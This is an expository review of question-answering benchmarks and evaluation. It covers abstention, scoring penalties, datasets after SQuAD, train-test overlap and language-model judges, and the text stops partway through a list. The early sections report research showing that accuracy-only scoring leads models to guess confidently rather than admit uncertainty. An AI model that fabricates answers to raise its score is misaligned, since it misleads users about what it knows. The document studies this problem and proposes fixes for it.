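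When a question has no answer, a search engine returns related text that doesn't answer it, much like the passages SQuAD 2.0 pairs with its unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on new questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the average share of right answers rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, and the share of correct abstentions fell by about 6 points. Hermes 3, a small model, accounted for more than half of that fall, dropping from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so for most models search did much more good than harm. Abstention improved when the search results contained evidence that the question had no answer.

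### Scores that reward guessing

One explanation for this guessing is that tests reward it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce confident, plausible falsehoods partly because most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A model whose best guess is right with probability *q* can expect a score of *q* from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is better however small *q* is. Even a blind guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a higher expected score than abstaining. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

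"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and might still rate an honest abstention below a decent answer with invented details. SQuAD 2.0 is better than most by this standard, because abstaining can earn a point. But it earns one only when the passage contains no answer, so a system that is unsure of its answer still does best by guessing unless it thinks the passage probably has none.

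Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. A benchmark picks a level of confidence *t* and tells the model that a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above 0 exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and should abstain, while one that is 90 percent sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. Some human exams work in a similar way, including the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges and older versions of the American SAT.

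*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument and tests it on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The experiment used four leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It added a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high rank would leave it out. When each question came with its scoring rule, every model scored higher with the safeguard, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

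The mathematics is sound for a test-taker that tries only to maximize its score. The experiment shows that which system looks better depends on the scoring, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores caused the guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for that explanation when they tested versions of an open model, Tülu 3, saved after each stage of training. Abstention fell in the final stage, which rewards the model for replies that a program can verify as correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

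Teaching a model to abstain is harder than it sounds. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on questions about dates, some of which have no answer. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had no husband. They used supervised training, in which the model imitates correct replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and receives a reward for good ones, including correct abstentions. They then tested the models on SQuAD 2.0, with 1,531 unanswerable questions, to see whether the skill carried over.

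| Model | Correct abstentions | Wrong abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| The same, after supervised training | 1,052 | 665 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 193 | 19 |
| The same, after supervised training | 1,062 | 330 |

These rows show results after training on the easier of two sets of date questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to carry over to other kinds of question. The larger model is a partial exception, since supervised training raised its correct abstentions more than fivefold but also added 311 wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, the small model had a higher exact-match score than GPT-4o on the date questions but almost never abstained on SQuAD 2.0.

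The reward probably contributed. A correct abstention earned 1 point, but a perfect answer earned 2, one for matching the reference exactly and one for overlapping with its wording. Putting *f* = 2 into the formula for SQuAD 2.0 raises the cut-off from one half to two thirds, so the model gained by answering unless it thought the chance that the question had no answer was above two thirds. In addition, only 12.4 percent of the easier training questions were unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to half, the model abstained on everything.

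## What later question-answering datasets kept and changed

The builders of SQuAD decided who would write the questions, how much text would accompany each one, what form an answer could take and how a script would score it. Most question-answering datasets of the next few years changed one or two of these decisions and kept the rest. One reason for building new datasets was that systems came close to human scores on each one within months or a year, as Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) observed in *TriviaQA*.

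Later datasets changed SQuAD's scoring less than its other features. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) reviews nine datasets of short factual questions besides SQuAD, published between 2013 and 2019. Researchers score five of them with both exact match and F1.

### Who asks the question

SQuAD questions repeat words from the passage partly because their writers could see it. For NewsQA (2016), Trischler and colleagues collected 119,633 questions about 12,744 CNN articles from writers who saw only each article's headline and bullet-point summary. One summary reports that three women will share the 2011 Nobel Peace Prize, and the example questions ask who they were and what country they came from. A second group of workers saw the whole article and highlighted the answer, or reported that there was none. When these workers disagreed, a third group chose among their answers.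 About 9.5 percent of the questions ended up with an agreed "no answer".

Trischler and colleagues tested how far word matching would go by scoring each sentence on the words it shared with the question, counting rare words more, and picking the sentence with the highest score. This found the sentence with the answer 79.4 percent of the time on SQuAD, about as often as the Stanford group's logistic regression with its 180 million features, but 35.4 percent of the time on NewsQA. News articles are longer than SQuAD passages, which makes the search harder, but length was not the main cause of the lower score. When Trischler and colleagues joined SQuAD passages into documents of about 40 sentences, the method still found the right sentence 71 percent of the time.

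The NewsQA paper's hand-labeled samples of 1,000 questions from each dataset show a smaller difference. Plain word matching was enough to answer 32.7 percent of the NewsQA questions and 39.8 percent of the SQuAD ones. Questions that required inference or combining information from several sentences made up 33.9 percent of the NewsQA sample and 20.5 percent of the SQuAD sample.

Joshi and colleagues used questions written independently of the text. They took 95,956 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searched the web for each question, leaving out the trivia sites, and added Wikipedia pages about the people and things it mentions. They kept only documents that contain the answer. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. The supporting text mentions that the campaign inspired the 1957 novel *The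 Guns of Navarone* and the film of the same name.

In a sample of 100 TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia evidence, 40 percent required information from several sentences, about three times the share in SQuAD. BiDAF, one of the best SQuAD systems of the time, answered 40 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 68 percent on SQuAD.

The human score on TriviaQA was 79.7 percent, which mostly reflects how many of the questions could be answered from the documents. The one annotator who took the test abstained when a document contained the words of the answer but not the facts that the question depends on. The documents contained the necessary facts for about 80 percent of the questions, so the annotator got nearly all of the answerable ones right.

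Natural Questions (2019) has 323,045 questions from Google's search logs. Unlike trivia writers, people who type a question into a search engine usually don't know the answer and don't add clues to rule out other answers. For each question, an annotator looked through a Wikipedia page, which has 131 paragraphs on average, and selected the paragraph that answers the question (the long answer), if there was one. The annotator also selected a short answer within that paragraph when possible. About half of the training questions have no answer on the page.

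Search logs are private and contain few queries in many languages, so *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) used another way to get questions from people who wanted to know the answer. Native speakers of 11 languages saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that the snippet did not answer. The question could be about anything, so a snippet about apples might prompt someone to ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched Google for a Wikipedia article in the same language, and annotators looked for an answer in it. The dataset has about 204,000 questions.

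Clark and colleagues argue that a dataset stays hard when its question writers haven't seen the answers. By early 2020, systems had mostly solved SQuAD and CoQA, whose question writers had seen the text, but not Natural Questions or QuAC, whose writers had not. This gives the argument some support, but Natural Questions also has far longer documents and many questions without an answer, which may also make it harder.

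Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, tested how much those two features matter. ETC, a language model designed for long documents, had an F1 of 57.4 on the short answers of Natural Questions. When they gave it the right paragraph and told it whether to expect a short answer, a long one or none, its F1 rose to 68.3. A single human annotator, without this help, scored 57.5. Much of the difficulty came from finding the paragraph and deciding when to abstain, two steps that SQuAD 1.1 had removed from the task.

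### What a reader must combine

In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) objected that most SQuAD questions can be answered by matching the question with one sentence. They wanted questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers could seldom think of a sensible question about two arbitrary paragraphs, so the researchers paired paragraphs connected by a Wikipedia link.

One of the 112,779 questions in HotpotQA asks for the previous band of the Mother Love Bone member who died days before the band's album "Apple" was due out. A paragraph about Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph about a different album names Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the answer. Yang and colleagues call a linking entity like Wood the bridge entity.

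HotpotQA also includes comparison questions, which can be tricky to write because some need only one article to answer. For "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", a reader can stop after learning that Iron Maiden is British. "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles. Questions like this one have yes-or-no answers, which SQuAD had excluded. Workers marked the sentences they had relied on, so a system can be scored on its evidence as well as its answer.

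The test has two versions. In one, the system gets the two paragraphs it needs, mixed with eight others that share words with the question. In the other, it must search the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article.

Yang and colleagues kept HotpotQA's test hard by leaving out questions that a neural network could already answer. The network confidently answered 60 percent of the questions that seemed to need two paragraphs, and these went into the training set. A check by hand found that about 93 percent of these training questions did need two paragraphs, compared with 92 percent of the development questions, so the need to combine facts did not explain why the remaining questions were hard for the network. HotpotQA is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), which describes a system that turns text into a graph of facts, reports results on 500 of its development questions.

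*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) kept SQuAD's format of asking questions about a single passage, but its questions require adding, subtracting, counting, sorting or comparing. Dua, Wang and colleagues chose Wikipedia passages with many numbers, such as summaries of American football games. As crowdworkers wrote questions, the BiDAF model tried to answer them, and workers could submit only the questions it got wrong.

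| What the passage says | Question | Answer | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million | How much more than the estimate? | 4,300,000 | $16.3 million |
| Forces captured a village on 2 March 1992; the army formed a battlegroup to counterattack the next day | On what date did it form the battlegroup? | 3 March 1992 | 2 March 1992 |
| Matt Prater kicks one field goal and John Kasay three | Who kicked the most? | John Kasay | Matt Prater |

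Each of BiDAF's answers is a phrase of the right type from the relevant part of the passage. Choosing such a phrase is the shortcut that Weissenborn and colleagues had described in SQuAD systems.

On DROP, which has 96,567 questions, the best existing system had an F1 of 32.7, while experts scored 96.4. A new network that could also count, add and subtract reached 47.0. The systems scored low partly because workers had to write questions that a system of this kind would fail. Still, experts found the questions easy, so the gap between systems and people was real. The harder questions also cost more. Dua and colleagues spent about $60,000, or 62 cents a question including checks, while wages for SQuAD's questions came to roughly 13 cents each.

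DROP keeps SQuAD's exact match but uses a stricter F1, which is 0 whenever the numbers in the predicted and reference answers differ. A date with the right day and month but the wrong year scores 0.67 under SQuAD's F1 and 0 under DROP's.

DROP's arithmetic questions seem to have been a larger departure from SQuAD than HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, since the ranking of methods differed more from SQuAD's on DROP than on HotpotQA.

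### What form the answer takes

Microsoft's MS MARCO replaced SQuAD's answer spans with answers that human editors wrote in their own words after reading passages from web pages. Its questions come from users of the search engine Bing or the voice assistant Cortana. According to Srivastava and Memon, the dataset grew from 100,000 questions in 2016 to 1,010,916 in 2018, with 8.8 million passages.

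Exact match makes little sense for full sentences, so researchers used two measures from translation and summarization. BLEU-1 is essentially the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both answers, even with other words in between. Because both measures compare words, a correct answer can score low if it is phrased differently. For example, "The trip takes about two hours" and "It takes 120 minutes" share only one word. MS MARCO's natural answers thus brought back the marking problem that SQuAD's spans were meant to avoid.

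QuAC and CoQA, both from 2018, made the questions part of a conversation, so a system has to keep track of what the speakers have already mentioned. CoQA's answers are free text, and its questioners could see the passage. QuAC's questioners saw only a small snippet of the Wikipedia text and had to ask about a particular subject.

Clark and colleagues count CoQA among the datasets that systems had mostly solved and QuAC among those they had not. Free-text answers and follow-up questions alone evidently did not keep a dataset hard for long. The difference between CoQA and QuAC fits the argument that whether question writers can see the text matters more, although two datasets are too few to settle it.

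### Which language

Translating SQuAD was a quick way to get a test in another language. For XQuAD (2019), translators put 1,190 SQuAD questions and their passages into ten languages. MLQA (2019) uses about 12,000 new English questions in SQuAD's style. Software matched the English articles with passages in six other languages, and the questions were then translated.

Clark and colleagues object that translated text keeps traces of English, such as its word order. Translated questions also cover topics that interest English speakers, whereas TyDi QA has a Bengali question about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit an English collection would be unlikely to mention. Clark and colleagues also point out that XQuAD's translators saw the question and the passage together, which encourages them to use the same words in both.

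They measured the effect by counting the words a question shares with a 200-character window around the answer, leaving out the 100 most common words.

| Average shared words | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Arabic | 1.29 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Russian | 1.13 | not included | 0.16 |

The English part of XQuAD is SQuAD's own text, and it has the highest overlap in the table. The overlap therefore came mostly from SQuAD, and it remained in the translations without increasing.

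Translating the same questions into every language makes scores comparable, so a lower score in one language means that the system handles that language worse. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that TyDi QA scores are not comparable across languages, because the questions, the annotators and the size of Wikipedia all differ.

The TyDi QA paper also tests how much SQuAD's training questions help with real questions in other languages. It uses a simpler version of TyDi QA in which the system is given the right passage, as in SQuAD. It compares two copies of multilingual BERT, a version of Google's model that covers many languages, one trained on TyDi QA and the other on SQuAD 1.1.

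| F1 on TyDi QA with the passage given | Trained on TyDi QA | Trained on SQuAD | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.8 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Arabic | 81.7 | 60.3 | 85.8 |
| Telugu | 83.3 | 49.3 | 97.1 |
| Average without English | 79.0 | 56.4 | 90.9 |

Clark and colleagues conclude that SQuAD-style questions are of very limited value for training a system to answer questions like theirs. The English row doesn't support such a strong conclusion, since training on SQuAD scored within 3.4 points of training on their own questions. That row covers only a few hundred questions, but it suggests that most of the loss in the other languages came from the change of language.

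Matching words is also harder in many languages than in English. In a Russian question about the distance from Uranus to Earth, the names of both planets have different endings than in the sentence that answers it. An Arabic question spells "Mozart" differently from its article. SQuAD's methods also had to change. Clark and colleagues left Thai and Japanese out of the simpler version because some of the existing software needs spaces between words, which those languages do not use the way English does.

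### How many people mark the answer

SQuAD's development and test questions have at least three recorded answers each. For a sample of Natural Questions, Google collected 25 per question, enough to show how much people disagree and how well they perform as a group. Asai and Choi compare the ETC model with one annotator and with the combined answers of all 25, known as the super-annotator.

| F1 on Natural Questions | Long answer | Short answer |
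|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| 25 annotators combined | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| ETC | 75.8 | 57.4 |

The system had already reached the level of a single annotator, the human comparison used in SQuAD 1.1, but on the same questions it was 11 points behind the group on long answers and 18 points behind on short ones. A claim that a machine has matched people therefore depends heavily on how many people the human score is based on.

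Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from ambiguous questions. *Answering Ambiguous Open-domain Questions* (2020) reports that any two annotators gave the same short answer only 49.2 percent of the time, on a test set with five answers per question, and attributes this largely to ambiguity. Someone who asks where the telephone area code 571 is located might want a list of cities, a list of counties or a general region. However, the figure understates agreement because answers had to match exactly, so even small differences in wording counted as disagreement.

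Annotators also disagreed about whether there was an answer at all. Asai and Choi found that two annotators agreed on this for 78.9 percent of the questions in Natural Questions. To find out why so many questions went unanswered, they examined 450 from Natural Questions and 350 in five languages from TyDi QA, all of which the original annotators had unanimously judged to have no answer. The TyDi QA column gives the lowest and highest share among the five languages, with 50 or 100 questions sampled in each.

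| Reason | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question with the wrong page, or no good page | 25% | 50–74% | When a season of a television series came out on DVD |
| Needs a longer explanation | 20% | 0–11% | How two breeds of mountain dog differ |
| Needs several paragraphs | 6% | 0–32% | How many Indian states have an international border |
| Unclear what the person wants | 38% | 2–14% | Only the name of a band and its album |
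| False assumption | 3% | 0–6% | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 (none did) |
| Annotators missed the answer | 8% | 1–18% | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* |

Crowdworkers deliberately wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. In Natural Questions and TyDi QA, the "unanswerable" label covers several different problems, and many of the questions have good answers elsewhere. For Natural Questions, about three quarters of the answers that Asai and Choi found to the factual questions were on websites other than Wikipedia. TyDi QA's builders had removed tables and fact boxes from the articles, which also removed some of the answers.

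Unanswerable questions written on purpose, as in SQuAD 2.0, are easier to recognize than those that occur naturally, as in Natural Questions. One of the best systems for SQuAD 2.0 judged correctly whether a question had an answer 94.1 percent of the time, while ETC did so 82.5 percent of the time on Natural Questions. A page can partly answer a real question, and careful readers can disagree about whether that counts as an answer.

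### From one passage to an encyclopedia

People who need an answer seldom have the right paragraph in front of them. In 2017 Danqi Chen and colleagues built DrQA, which answers questions from all of English Wikipedia. According to Srivastava and Memon, Chen's team tested it with the SQuAD 1.1 development questions and their answers, but without the passages, and again scored it by exact match.

DrQA works in two stages. A retriever searches the encyclopedia for a few articles that look relevant, and a reader, a span-picking network like those built for SQuAD, selects the answer from them. The retriever uses a standard search formula called TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in an article and rare elsewhere:

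weight = times the word occurs in the article × log(number of articles / number of articles that contain the word)

If there are 5 million articles, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A word found in only 500 of them has a weight of about 9.2 each time it occurs. An article's score is roughly the sum over the words it shares with the question. DrQA also counts pairs of neighboring words, which helps with names.

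SQuAD questions are a poor test of a system that has to find the passage itself. This is partly because some of them, like "What year did Albert die?", can't be answered unless the system is given the passage, however good its search. HotpotQA avoided this by requiring crowdworkers to use complete names, so most of its questions still make sense when the system has to search all of Wikipedia.

For other SQuAD questions, the right passage is too easy to find by search, because the writers reused its rare words. Clark and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Kenton Lee, Ming-Wei Chang and Kristina Toutanova, which found that TF-IDF search was hard to beat on datasets whose question writers had seen the answer text. On other datasets, search methods that learn to match meaning did better. A researcher who tested only on SQuAD could have concluded that learned search was not worth using.

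The development questions also come from only 48 articles, a tiny part of the encyclopedia.

Most researchers adopted Lee and colleagues' replacement, an open version of Natural Questions. Lee and colleagues kept only questions with a short answer of at most five words or word pieces and discarded the pages. The test set has 3,610 questions. The people who asked the questions had not seen any particular text, so the questions rarely depend on one, though they are often vague in other ways.

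### Answers that also occur in the training data

A system that is given no passage can also answer from memory, and the same question may have appeared in its training data. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020), Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel checked how often test questions repeat training questions in open Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a smaller set collected through a search engine.

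To find repeated answers, the researchers normalized all answers as SQuAD's scoring script does and counted a test question if any of its accepted answers also appeared as an answer in the training set. Repeated questions were harder to find because their wording may differ. For 1,000 test questions from each dataset, annotators looked at up to 50 training questions with similar answers and judged whether any asked the same thing.

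| Test set | Question also in the training set | Answer also in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Open Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

TriviaQA has higher answer overlap because it accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 in open Natural Questions. The repeated questions are harder to justify. In 81 percent of a sample of them, the test and training versions differed by only one or two words. For example, Bob Geldof is the answer to both a test question about who played Pink in *Pink Floyd The Wall* and a training question about who played Pink in the movie *The Wall*.

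Lewis and colleagues then divided each test set into three parts and scored existing systems on each. Fusion-in-Decoder, the strongest, retrieves 100 documents and writes an answer based on them. T5 and BART are language models that answer from memory after training on the questions. The last system in the table finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. All figures are exact-match scores on open Natural Questions.

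| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the nearest answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Fusion-in-Decoder answered about half of all questions but only about a third of the new ones. BART, a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, did no better than copying. Multiplying each model's score on a group of questions by that group's share of the total gives a rough estimate of where its right answers came from. Repeated questions accounted for a little under half of Fusion-in-Decoder's right answers, about 70 percent of T5's and more than 85 percent of BART's.

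The fall in scores may not be due to memory alone. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to be in the training set, so the questions without overlap tend to have rarer answers, which would be harder even for a system that had memorized nothing. Repetition is also realistic, since many people ask a search engine the same things, and a company serving them may be content with a system that remembers. But the overall score mixes memory with the ability to answer something new, and it ranks T5 well above BART without showing that both mostly repeat what they were trained on. In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues later divided the new questions into those that combine familiar elements in an unfamiliar way and those about a person or thing absent from the training data.

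SQuAD was less exposed to this problem because Rajpurkar and colleagues kept each article entirely in one part of the data, and because an answer has to come from the passage. The three open-domain datasets used more realistic questions but were divided at random by question, so near-copies of one question could appear in both the training and test data.

### The datasets compared

| Dataset | Kept from SQuAD | Changed |
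|---|---|---|
| NewsQA (2016) | Crowdworkers, spans, exact match and F1 | News articles; question writers saw only a headline and summary |
| MS MARCO (2016, enlarged 2018) | Text supplied with each question | Search queries; web pages; answers that editors wrote |
| TriviaQA (2017) | Answers that occur in the text, exact match and F1 | Quiz questions; text collected afterward |
| QuAC (2018) | Wikipedia text | Conversation; the person asking saw only a snippet |
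| CoQA (2018) | Question writers saw the passage | Conversation; free-text answers, including yes and no |
| HotpotQA (2018) | Crowdworkers, Wikipedia, mostly spans | Facts from two articles; some yes-or-no answers; marked evidence |
| DROP (2019) | One Wikipedia passage, crowdworkers, exact match | Counting and arithmetic; answers outside the passage; stricter F1 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | Wikipedia, answers marked in the text | Search queries; whole pages; up to 25 annotators; many questions without an answer |
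| Open Natural Questions (2019) | Short answers, exact match | No passage; the system searches Wikipedia or answers from memory |
| XQuAD (2019) | SQuAD's own questions and passages | Ten more languages |
| MLQA (2019) | SQuAD's format | Six more languages, with matched articles |
| TyDi QA (2020) | Wikipedia, mostly spans | Eleven languages without translation; questions from people who didn't know the answer; whole articles |

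## Grading the free-form answers of language models

The SQuAD scoring script is designed for systems that copy their answers from a text. Language models write whole sentences, so the script marks many of their correct answers wrong. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge instead. It receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

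### Why a correct sentence scores badly

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about a video game's release date. The reference answer is "8 September 2010", and a model replied "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010." The table compares that reply with an invented short answer that gets the year wrong.

| | Correct sentence | Wrong date |
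|---|---|---|
| System's answer | Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010. | 8 September 2011 |
| Words after clean-up | 9 | 3 |
| Words shared with the reference | 3 | 2 |
| Precision | 3/9 | 2/3 |
| Recall | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

The wrong date gets the higher F1. If the model had added twenty words of true background about the game, its F1 would have fallen to 0.19.

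A common fix is to accept any reply that contains the reference answer. This works if the reference is "1995" and the model writes that Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995. It fails on the video game question, because the reply puts the month before the day. It also accepts a reply that mentions the reference answer but says it is wrong.

### Checking the answers by hand

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, ran 12 systems on 301 questions from the open version of Natural Questions, which comes without passages. Two of the researchers graded all 1,490 different answers without knowing which system had produced them. They could use a search engine, and a third person settled their 202 disagreements.

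The table shows the percentage of answers from four of the systems that each method marked correct. InstructGPT is an OpenAI language model from 2022. EMDR² and DPR search Wikipedia and give short answers.

| System | Exact match | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
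| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Exact match gave InstructGPT a very low score when its prompt had no examples, but human graders accepted almost six times as many of its answers. With examples, it had the highest human score of the 12 systems, although its lead over EMDR² is too small to be reliable with only 301 questions. The examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points and its human score by only 4, so most of the exact-match gain came from shorter answers.

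People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Of these, 50.3 percent gave the reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6 percent were for questions with several possible answers, and 15.0 percent were more or less specific than the reference. About 14 percent came from ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers, one of which gave the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

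Word overlap also ranked the systems badly. Kendall's tau between the exact-match and human rankings was only 0.23, so the two disagreed on the order of about 25 of the 66 pairs of systems. F1 reached 0.37, BEM 0.70 and InstructGPT as a judge 0.75. The argument that a crude measure ranks systems correctly had relied on the systems answering in much the same form. Here two systems wrote sentences and ten gave short answers, so exact match partly ranked them by style.

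Kamalloo and colleagues also tested reference answers written as search patterns that allow for variations in wording, using 444 questions from an older question-answering competition. Grading with these patterns ranked seven systems in the same order as human grading did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but it underestimated accuracy by about 10 points on average.

Wang and colleagues marked far more answers, from five systems on 3,020 Natural Questions items and 1,938 TriviaQA items. For the language models they used the containment rule, and for Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which gives short answers, they used exact match. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

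| System | Word matching | People |
|---|---|---|
| FiD with a search component | 59.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 |

Word matching ranked FiD above ChatGPT and people ranked it below, the only pair out of order in this table. A second table in the same paper has different human scores for the same systems, and three of its ten pairs are out of order. On TriviaQA, word matching and people agree on the order in both tables, although the paper's text states that no automatic method matched people's ranking on either dataset. The evidence that word matching misranks systems is therefore weaker here than in the 301-question check, but the evidence that it underrates them is stronger, at least on Natural Questions, where the gap is 10 to 17 points in the table above and 5 to 20 in the second. On TriviaQA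 the gap is 7 to 8 points in the first table and 0 to 5 in the second.

### Trained matchers outside SQuAD

BEM, the matcher that Google trained on SQuAD answers, did well on SQuAD and fairly well in the 301-question check. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) tested BEM on the either-or questions of ROPES. FLAN-T5 XL, a Google language model, answered 1,688 of them, and the researchers marked its answers by hand.

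| Measure | Disagreements with people |
|---|---|
| F1, pass mark 0.5 | 51 |
| F1, pass mark 0.7 | 100 |
| Exact match | 102 |
| F1, pass mark 0.3 | 303 |
| BEM | 702 |

BEM misjudged 42 percent of the answers. It accepted "less" for "more" and "Thursday" for "Wednesday", wrong answers that are close in meaning to the right ones. SQuAD systems had seldom made such errors, so BEM had few examples to learn from.

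Li and colleagues adapted seven rules for acceptable answers from those of quiz competitions and had GPT-4 generate about 4,000 examples. They trained a classifier smaller than a megabyte on these examples and the SQuAD and ROPES ratings, then tested it on 371 disputed responses from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The classifier agreed with the final ruling on 36 percent of them. Exact match rejected every response, which agreed with the ruling on 32 percent. Accepting every response would have agreed with it on 68 percent, more than any matcher in the test.

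The systems in these three papers are now several generations old. Word matching is still a weak way to grade answers, because newer models also answer in sentences. In 2023 Kamalloo and colleagues saw no substitute for human evaluation, but their main language-model judge was InstructGPT, and the grades given by later models have matched human grades much more closely.

### Judges on extractive datasets

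In 2025, Ho and colleagues tested judges on four datasets that are normally scored with exact match and F1. These were DROP, HotpotQA, the similar 2WikiMultihopQA, and Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a word like "she" refers to. Eight open models answered about 1,000 questions from each dataset. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Mistral, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

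Exact match and the judges gave very different scores. On HotpotQA, Mistral's larger model scored 7.1 by exact match and 84.6 with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge.

To find out which was more accurate, two of the researchers graded the answers to a sample of 200 questions. They dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong, which left 161 questions and 1,288 answers. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with their grades, averaged over the eight answering models.

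| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| F1, pass mark 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

Lowering the pass mark to 0.3 raised F1's correlation to only 0.45. Exact match did worst with Llama 3.1 70B. None of that model's answers in the sample matched a reference exactly, often because it added a unit, as in "93.5%" for "93.5".

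The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, was not equally good at every type of answer.

| Type of answer | Answers marked | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 0.35 |
| Date | 16 | 1.00 |

Answers about jobs are difficult to grade because people often have several jobs. For a question about the profession two film-makers shared, the reference answer is "actor". A model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the judge accepted and the human marker rejected. The judge was more lenient than people on such questions. The job figure comes from only nine questions, each with eight answers, and the perfect score for dates comes from only two questions.

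The judges did slightly better without the passage. Qwen's correlation was 0.85 with the original prompt, which included six worked examples, and removing the passage raised it to 0.91. Bulian and colleagues had seen the same small effect with BEM. A grader who has the question and a sound reference answer rarely needs the passage.

The 39 discarded questions matter as much as the correlations, because nearly a fifth of the sample had a wrong reference answer, and a judge that compares a right answer with a wrong reference will usually reject it. The correlations were measured only with references that people had already checked.

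### Grading a list piece by piece

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, tested a judge on answers with several parts. Their 9,045 questions each have a list of three to ten items as the answer, such as the Academy Awards won by the film *All Quiet on the Western Front*. A model has to answer from memory. The scoring has four steps:

1. A program splits the reference list and the model's list into items.
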